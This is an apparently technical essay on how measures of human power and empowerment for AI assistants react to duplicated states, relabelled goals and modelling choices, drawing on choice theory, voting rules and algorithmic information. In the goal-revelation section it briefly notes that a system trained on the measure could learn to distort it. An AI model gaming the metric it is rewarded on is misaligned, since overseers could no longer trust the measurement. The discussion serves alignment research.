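Treating copies as real options makes sense when predicting what a machine will do, if its inputs distinguish the copies and its goals may depend on them. But the prison cell with ten light switches then still outranks the workshop with 1,000 useful results, and anyone can raise a score by describing the same building in more detail.

Heitzig and Potham derive their measure of human power from axioms, so we can check how it treats duplicates. Their neutrality axiom makes the names of goals irrelevant. Another axiom requires the score to stay the same when a goal the person can't reach is added. No axiom requires this when a reachable goal is listed twice. For one part of their derivation, they considered axioms about refining the model but left them out because the notation would be complicated.

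Suppose a person at the fork never makes a mistake and has one goal for each room. The score is 1 bit with one right-hand room, log₂ 3 (1.58 bits) with two free copies, and log₂(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) (0.58 bits) with two random copies. Random copies lower the score below 1 bit because an axiom that favours reliable attainment requires the exponent ζ to be greater than 1. With ζ = 1, the score would stay at 1 bit.

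*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* writes the score as log₂ N + log₂ p, where N is the number of goals and p is the probability of an abstract "success" when every goal is equally likely. This explains why adding an unreachable goal doesn't change the score but adding a copy of a goal does. At the fork, N is 2 and p is 1. A third, unreachable goal raises N to 3 and lowers p to 2/3, so the score stays the same. A third goal that the person can always attain, such as a copy of one of the first two, raises N to 3 and leaves p at 1, so the score rises.

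Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list of goals can distort the score if it includes some goals in many more variations than others. In an appendix they suggest deriving the goals from the world model, in the simplest case by making every state a goal. This prevents anyone from tampering with the goal list separately, but whoever draws up the list of states then determines how many variations each goal has.

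### Labels from the physical world

The philosopher Ian Carter wanted to measure freedom without judging which actions are valuable. As Cote recounts, Carter began with a formula by Hillel Steiner,

freedom = F / (F + U),

where F is the number of actions a person is free to perform and U is the number that others prevent. Suppose L and R are open and somebody has locked a third room, M. The formula gives 2/3. If the modeller lists eight wallpapers for R, it gives 9/10, and if the modeller lists eight for M instead, it gives 2/10.

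Carter therefore needed a rule for what counts as one action. On Alvin Goldman's theory, a driver who signals a turn by putting an arm out of the window performs two actions, and further descriptions might add more without end. Carter chose Donald Davidson's theory, on which the driver performs one action, a bodily movement that can be described in several ways. To take account of consequences, Carter weighted each movement by the region of space and time that its foreseeable effects occupy, measured on a grid, and counted any overlap between regions only once. Trips in a red car and a blue car overlap almost completely, so the second car adds little to the total.

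Cote's examples show that overlap is often the wrong label to use here. Two pizzerias in different buildings barely overlap, so by this measure they add as much freedom as a Thai restaurant and a Korean one. Playing chess, marking essays and watching a film are very different activities, but a person can do any of them at a computer while sitting in the same place and making much the same movements. By Carter's rule, a blue room and a green room behind separate doors would be two options, while a single room that someone repaints on request would be little more than one.

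A further problem arises when labels measure how similar two options are, not just whether they are the same. For example, four shades of paint could be equally spaced and numbered 0 to 3. Under a plausible rule for diversity, the better of two shades to add to a menu is the one farther from its nearest neighbour already on the menu.

1. Shades 0 and 3 are equally good additions to {1, 2}, so {0, 1, 2} ties with {1, 2, 3}.
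2. Shades 1 and 3 are equally good additions to {0, 2}, so {0, 1, 2} ties with {0, 2, 3}.
3. Shade 0 is a better addition to {2, 3} than shade 1, so {0, 2, 3} beats {1, 2, 3}, although both tie with {0, 1, 2}.

Cote reports a theorem by Martin van Hees that rules out a consistent ranking of this kind when there are at least four options. Any measure that gives each menu a number ranks menus consistently, so it must break the rule in some cases. Labelling options only as "same" or "different" avoids the conflict in this example, but then someone has to decide how far apart two shades must be to count as different.

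### Labels from goals

Choice theorists met the problem of copies when predicting how people travel. In the *logit model*, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its utility, so the ratio between two options' probabilities doesn't depend on what else is available. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) gives the classic counterexample, citing Gérard Debreu and Daniel McFadden. A traveller is equally likely to take a car or a blue bus. When the operator adds a red bus that differs only in colour, the model gives each option a probability of 1/3. The car's probability falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although the traveller doesn't care about colour.

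The share of reward functions that favour L falls by the same amount when R gets a second free copy, and for the same reason. The logit model is equivalent to adding an independent random bonus to the utility of every option, including each bus.

*RLHF and IIA* (2023) finds this fault in reward models, which developers train on human choices and then use to train language models. Its example uses three guesses at a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". If people are equally likely to prefer dogs or cats, a logit model gives "dog" a probability of 1/2 against "cat" alone, but only 1/3 when "feline" is added. The paper's alternative, the dichotomy model, drops the independence property and keeps "dog" at 1/2.

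Some power measures contain the logit formula too. Heitzig and Potham's examples often use a *Boltzmann-rational* person, who chooses actions by this formula. Suppose such a person at the fork presses the correct button nine times in ten, which gives a power of 0.70 bits. Adding a second button for the right-hand door lowers the chance of success to 9/11 when the person wants L, because two buttons are now wrong, and raises it to 18/19 when the person wants R. Power falls to 0.65 bits. The drop is sensible if the second button is real and distracts people, but an artefact if the modeller has listed one button twice.

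Voting theory has a requirement much like indifference to free copies, and some voting rules meet it. Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, defined *clones* as candidates that every voter ranks next to each other, and required that adding clones make no material difference to the result. Plurality voting fails this requirement. Suppose nine people vote on where to meet, and the right-hand room beats L by five votes to four. If the ballot lists a blue room and a green room in place of the right-hand room, and the five voters split three to two between them, L wins with four votes.

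Tideman's *ranked pairs* rule compares the candidates two at a time and builds an overall ranking, starting with the largest majorities. Blue and green each beat L by five to four, so a right-hand room still wins. The original rule was independent of clones in almost all cases, and Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule*, made it independent in all cases by breaking ties in a particular way.

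This success is consistent with the impossibility argument because the voters' rankings show which candidates are clones, information that the candidates' names don't contain. In a power measure, goals could take the place of voters, and two states would be clones if they were adjacent in the ranking under every goal in the reward prior. With independent rewards, the blue and green rooms are not clones, since L's reward falls between theirs for a third of reward functions. They would be clones if every goal gave them the same reward.

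It is therefore reasonable to require that a score stay the same when states are renamed, and when they are split or merged in any way that preserves the labels the modeller has declared.

Taking labels from goals can make a power measure redundant. Carter pointed out this problem for freedom, building on an argument by Will Kymlicka. If an option adds to a person's freedom only because it serves something valuable, that value is already a reason to protect the option, and a measure of overall freedom adds nothing. Similarly, designers who label states only by whether the vases are intact could penalize broken vases directly. The objection has less force when the labels distinguish states without ranking them. A designer who knows that L and R differ in some way that people may care about, but not which one they will want, can still use a power measure to check whether the agent's actions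 keep both within reach.

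## Measures that do not start from a list of states

Measures that do not start from a list of states each replace one arbitrary choice in the score with another. A designer who knows roughly what people might care about can write down those goals without labelling each state. Other methods start from the signals an agent sends and receives, the length of the programs that describe its surroundings, or the information needed for many goals.

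### A list of goals about the world

Heitzig and Potham treat a goal as a statement about the world, such as "the person is in the right-hand room", and represent it by the set of states in which it is true. They score a person's power as I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, where C(g) is the person's discounted chance of attaining goal g.

Suppose a person at the fork has one goal for each room, and the modeller splits R into a blue and a green copy. The goal "in the right-hand room" now covers two states. A person who goes right still enters one of them for certain, whether the person or chance picks the colour, so the score stays at 1 bit. In general, C(g) depends only on when the person first enters the set of states that satisfy g. Splitting a state doesn't change those probabilities if the model of the person's behaviour stays the same. (In the earlier calculation, copies changed the score because every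 room was a separate goal.)

The score depends on the list of goals instead. Listing every goal twice doubles the sum, which adds 1 bit to every score and leaves rankings unchanged, but listing only some goals twice can change a ranking. Suppose Ann can reach L for certain and R half the time, while Ben can reach R for certain and L half the time. With ζ = 2, each scores log₂(1 + 1/4), or 0.32 bits. If R is the only room in the east wing, adding the goal "the person is in the east wing" counts R twice, which raises Ann's score to 0.58 bits and Ben's to 1.17.

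A program could remove this duplicate, because both statements are true in exactly the same states. But if the east wing also contains a broom cupboard that nobody wants to visit, the statements are no longer true in exactly the same states, and the program would need information that the cupboard doesn't matter.

The formula follows from seven axioms, which lead to it in four steps.

1. The score depends only on how attainable the goals are, not on their names. It rises when any goal becomes more attainable, unreachable goals add nothing, and goals that are equally attainable in two situations don't affect which one ranks higher. The score must then be a rising function of a sum, with one term for each goal.
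2. Making an easy goal more attainable, at the equal expense of a harder one, must raise the score. Each term must then grow faster and faster as C(g) rises.
3. Delaying all goals equally must not change which of two situations ranks higher. Each term must then be a power of C(g), with an exponent ζ greater than 1.
4. If a person acts in two unrelated situations at once, and each goal combines one goal from each, the scores must add. This requires the logarithm.

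Because ζ is greater than 1, irrelevant detail in the goals can lower the score. Suppose every goal at the fork also specifies how a coin lands in another town. The two goals become four, each achieved with probability 1/2, so with ζ = 2 the score falls from 1 bit to log₂(4 × (1/2)²) = 0 bits.

With ζ = 1, the coin would make no difference. A person who can bring about any of k outcomes scores log₂ k, and a person whose outcome is entirely random scores (1 − ζ) log₂ k. Heitzig and Potham choose ζ = 2 so that the second score is the negative of the first, which they interpret as nature holding all the power.

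The score also depends on the model of the person. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person picks the correct one of two buttons nine times in ten. With k buttons, each leading to a different goal, the score is log₂(k × (9/(k + 8))²). It rises from 0.70 bits for two buttons to 1.34 for eight, then falls back to 0.70 for 32. Empowerment, which ignores mistakes, would rise from 1 bit to 5 over the same range.

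### From attaining a goal to influencing the world

In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig connect this score to empowerment through what they call *goal revelation*, the mutual information between the goal a person is pursuing and the path the world then takes. It measures how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching.

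Suppose there are N goals, all equally likely in advance, and no path satisfies more than one of them. They prove that

B ≤ goal revelation ≤ information the person's actions send ≤ empowerment,

where B = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1) and e = 1 − 2^I/N. Here h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e, and B counts as 0 if e is above (N − 1)/N. Empowerment here covers the whole path, and each action may depend on what has happened so far.

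1. An observer can guess the goal by checking which one the person attained. This guess is wrong at most a fraction e of the time.
2. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how uncertain someone with that error rate can be. Subtracting this limit from log₂ N, the uncertainty at the outset, gives B.
3. The goal affects the path only through the person's actions, so the path can't reveal more about the goal than the actions send.
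4. Empowerment is a maximum over every possible way of behaving, including the way this person behaves.

On the slippery floor, where each goal succeeds nine times in ten, all four quantities are 0.53 bits if ζ = 1. With ζ = 2, B falls to 0.30 bits.

Because B rises with I, high individual power guarantees some goal revelation and some empowerment, but the reverse doesn't hold. In one example, a person has three steps to act and four goals, each to enter a different room. An assistant can offer one of two interfaces. The first is a board of seven switches that change only their own settings, and it leaves the rooms locked. At each step the person can flip one switch or wait, so there are 8³ distinguishable paths. The second lets the person enter any room at any step, which gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 paths, including the one in which they never enter a room.

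| Interface | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining each goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 9 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Open rooms | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 1 |

An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore offers the switchboard. The prison cell with ten light switches had the same problem, but here the list of goals shows that the switches are useless. A sensor that registered only the rooms would also fix the ranking, because the switchboard would then score 0.

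High goal revelation doesn't guarantee success either. Suppose an interface takes a person to whichever of two rooms they want nine times in ten and otherwise does nothing. An observer learns 0.9 bits about which room the person wants. If someone swaps the wires, the observer still learns 0.9 bits, but the person never reaches the room they want, and B with ζ = 1 drops from 0.53 bits to 0.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the scores in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, the person had eight actions and five possible outcomes, and each outcome was a goal. The probabilities were random, and the person always took the action most likely to attain the goal.

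| Scores compared | Average rank correlation | Same best state |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.75 | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and B | 0.62 | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and B | 0.58 | not reported |

The inequalities held in all 50,000 states, as they must. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and B 0.274. Two random picks from 50 states would agree only 2% of the time, so the scores are clearly related. Disagreements were also usually small. On average, the state with the highest B was at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. But agreement is more likely in these environments because they contain no useless switches or swapped wires. Agreement also weakened as the lists of actions and outcomes grew, with the correlation between empowerment and goal revelation falling from 0.86 with four actions and three outcomes to 0.70 with twelve actions and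 eight outcomes.

A second lower bound on goal revelation allows goals to overlap. Let P be how often people attain the goal they are pursuing, and K the average number of listed goals that come true, intended or not. Goal revelation is then at least

P log₂(P / q) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P) / (1 − q)), where q = K/N.

With eight goals, of which two come true on average, and P = 0.9, the bound is 1.37 bits. Listing every goal twice doubles both K and N, so the bound stays the same, but individual power rises by 1 bit. Listing only some goals twice can still change the bound. An operator could estimate P and K from usage records labeled with each person's goal and the goals that came true. The paper recommends the bound for monitoring a system, not for training one, because a system rewarded on the measurement could learn to distort it.

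### Using only actions and observations

These scores still need a model of the world's states to calculate each probability. Abel and colleagues define empowerment with only the two streams of signals at the agent's interface. They build on *directed information*,

I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁ … Aᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁ … Oᵢ₋₁), summed over steps i = 1 to n.

Each term measures how much the actions so far help predict the next observation, for someone who already knows the earlier observations. Empowerment is the largest total any permitted agent can achieve. According to *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026), Capdepuy introduced this form in 2011 so that actions could respond to observations. Abel and colleagues extend it by letting the modeller choose separate time windows for actions and observations.

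Hidden states don't appear in the formula, so splitting, merging or renaming them doesn't change the score as long as the probability of each observation after every history stays the same. Two modellers who agree on those probabilities get the same score, even if they describe what lies behind the doors in completely different ways.

The time windows affect the scores. The table gives scores for ten actions at the fork and with the lamp that the agent can switch on or off at every step.

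| Observations that count | Start of the fork | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| The tenth alone, as in the original definition | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| All ten | 1 bit | 10 bits |
| The tenth, given the first nine | 0 | 1 bit |

The last row shows the result of the new definition when the observation window contains only the tenth step. At the fork, the first observation already shows which room the agent is in, so the tenth adds no information. Abel and colleagues state that their definition reduces to the original one when the agent fixes its actions in advance and both windows cover every step. The lamp is a counterexample because it scores 10 bits under one definition and 1 bit under the other.

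The modeller also has to choose the interface, because the score still rises when observations include wallpaper the agent can select or the agent's own actions. The score also depends on which agents are permitted, since an agent with little memory or computing power can exert less influence. Reversing the roles of agent and environment gives *plasticity*, the influence of observations on actions. In a two-player poker game where each player's actions are the other's observations, Alice's empowerment equals Bob's plasticity.

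### Building states from predictions

POWER and reachability require states, which can be constructed from the streams. Two histories belong to the same group, called a *causal state*, if they give the same probabilities for all future observations, whatever the agent does next. A lamp with a working switch has only two causal states, on and off, however long the record of past presses.

For a single stream of observations, *Computational Mechanics* proves that causal states predict the future as well as the full history does, while storing as little information as possible. Any other grouping of histories that does both must match them, except on histories of probability zero. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) extends the construction to systems in which one stream drives another. *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* describes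 the simplest such case, in which the output depends only on the current input. Two inputs are then grouped together exactly when they give the same output probabilities, as with two buttons that open the same door.

The exception for histories with probability zero matters when measuring power. If an agent has never gone right, a recording of its behaviour contains no information about the right-hand room, so a modeller could group the histories in which it goes right in any way. The input-output version avoids this by using the output probabilities for every sequence of inputs, including untried ones. The modeller therefore needs experiments or a trusted model as well as the recording.

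*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) describes the result as the unique smallest model of its kind for a given input and output alphabet. Two modellers who start with different diagrams will get the same states if they agree on the alphabets and the probabilities. If they use different alphabets, they will get different states, even at the fork.

| What the sensor shows | Causal states | Empowerment over all observations |
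|---|---|---|
| The room, at every step | 3 | 1 bit |
| The room on arrival, then nothing | 2 | 1 bit |
| A light that comes on after either door | 1 | 0 |
| The room and one of two wallpapers the agent can choose for R | 4 | 1.58 bits |

In the second row, L and R become one causal state because everything after arrival looks the same, even though the agent chose which room it briefly saw. If each causal state gets one random reward, POWER assigns no value to this choice, so the modeller should also let rewards depend on the observations. In the third row, even the start merges with the rooms, because the light will be on at every future step whatever the agent does. The fourth row shows that free copies return as soon as the alphabet distinguishes them. A visible clock that never repeats would also create a new causal state at every step.

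### Weighting goals by the length of their descriptions

Causal states don't settle which goals are likely. One option, which Ofer favoured in the debate about the unread blog, is to give simpler goals more weight. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used a similar idea in a measure of intelligence that Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, examine. The score of a policy π is

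Σ w(ν) V(π, ν), with w(ν) = 2^−K(ν),

where the sum runs over environments ν that a program can describe, and V(π, ν) is the expected reward of π in ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest description of ν on a chosen universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program. An environment takes in actions and returns observations and rewards, so nobody has to list its states.

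The score applies to policies, but a modeller could use the same kind of weights to average over goals in POWER. This would reduce the effect of splitting. Picking out one of 1,024 wallpapers takes about 10 bits, so a goal about one wallpaper would have about 1/1,024 of the weight of a simple goal about the room. All 1,024 wallpaper goals together would weigh about as much as the simple goal. With 2,048 wallpapers, each weight would halve and the total would stay about the same.

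A program's length depends on the machine, since a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. This hardly matters for data compression, because changing the machine changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data. For a predictor based on these weights, changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors, which is a negligible share of a long stream of bits.

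Leike and Hutter show that an agent that has to act has no similar protection. Suppose the left door of the fork leads to a reward of 1 forever and the right door to a reward of 0 forever. Some universal machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. On that machine, every policy that starts by going left scores at least 0.999, and every policy that starts by going right scores at most 0.001. Another machine gives the same weight to the environment with the rewards swapped, so the policies that start by going right score higher on it.

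They also construct a "dogmatic" prior that can make an optimal agent follow almost any given policy, such as doing nothing. The prior puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally until the agent departs from the policy, and then never rewards the agent again. The agent follows the policy as long as it expects to earn more than a small amount ε by doing so. An agent that is optimal for a machine with such a prior can score close to the minimum on another machine, and an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum on a machine whose prior favors doing nothing.

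Another construction, for agents that care about only a fixed number of steps, uses a machine that scrambles the agent's actions with random bits. Averaged over all the scramblings, no action has any effect, so every policy is optimal.

If a modeller used such weights in POWER, the choice of machine could put L far above R or R far above L. But no choice could put either state above the start of the fork, because the average of max(r(L), r(R)) is at least as high as the average of r(L) or r(R) under any prior. The choice of machine can change how two states rank when neither offers everything the other does.

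We could try to exclude these machines as unnatural by requiring a short translator to and from some standard machine, but this rule might still allow them. With ε = 0.001, the dogmatic machine needs only about 10 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. In the other direction, the number of extra bits depends partly on the length of the policy's description, which is short for "do nothing". As Leike and Hutter point out, the rule also replaces the choice of machine with the choice of a standard machine. They report that Müller tried to avoid choosing one by averaging over how easily universal machines simulate each other, but the average he needed doesn't exist.

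### Information that many goals need

People with different goals may need the same facts about the world. This idea is part of the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which holds that a wide variety of agents will come to use the same concepts. If people do need the same facts, those facts could serve as labels without anyone picking particular goals.

As a simple case, suppose an agent sees a situation, stores one of k possible messages about it, and later chooses an action using only the message. If goals can depend on every combination of situation and action, and there are enough actions, every way of sorting the situations into k groups is the best way for some goal. No sorting suits all goals unless there are enough messages to distinguish every situation.

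Goals can agree on what to record if they all depend on the same outcomes. Suppose a workshop can make any of ten products from a piece of metal, and an agent can choose the machine setting using either the metal's type, which has four values, or its temperature, which has five. A setting based on type works 99% of the time, and one based on temperature always works. Whichever product the agent wants, it is best to record the type if the memory can distinguish four messages and the temperature if it can distinguish five. If type and temperature are independent, these two records share no information, so adding one message changes the best labels completely, even though all the goals agree at each memory size.

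Agreement among goals about what to record can also disappear as memory grows. Suppose a setting based on type still works 99% of the time, but each piece of metal is also perfect for one of the ten products. With four messages, recording the type is best for every goal. With a fifth, an agent that wants product 3 would use the extra message for some of the metal that is perfect for product 3, and an agent that wants product 7 would use it differently. Agreement among most goals is easier to find than agreement among all of them, but counting goals by permuting their values again requires a list of outcomes.

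*Natural Latents* (2025) studies when two agents can be sure of translating between their different concepts. A *natural latent* is a variable that accounts for everything that different parts of the observations have in common, and whose value can be worked out from any one part. The paper proves that these two conditions are necessary and sufficient for guaranteed translation.

Suppose two cameras photograph the room that the agent has entered at the fork. Each photograph clearly shows whether the room is L or R, along with unrelated specks of dust. The room is then a natural latent and the dust is not. If only one camera faces the wallpaper, the latent doesn't include the wallpaper's colour, because the other photograph contains no information about it. If both cameras face the wallpaper, the latent has to include the colour, because both photographs show it. Whether the method keeps the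 colour therefore depends on where someone put the cameras.

Sometimes no exact natural latent exists. If each camera mistakes L for R, or R for L, one time in ten, the room still explains why the photographs tend to agree, but neither photograph is enough to identify the room with certainty. Taking many photographs with each camera would help if the errors were independent, since the majority would almost always be right. The modeller would still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept.
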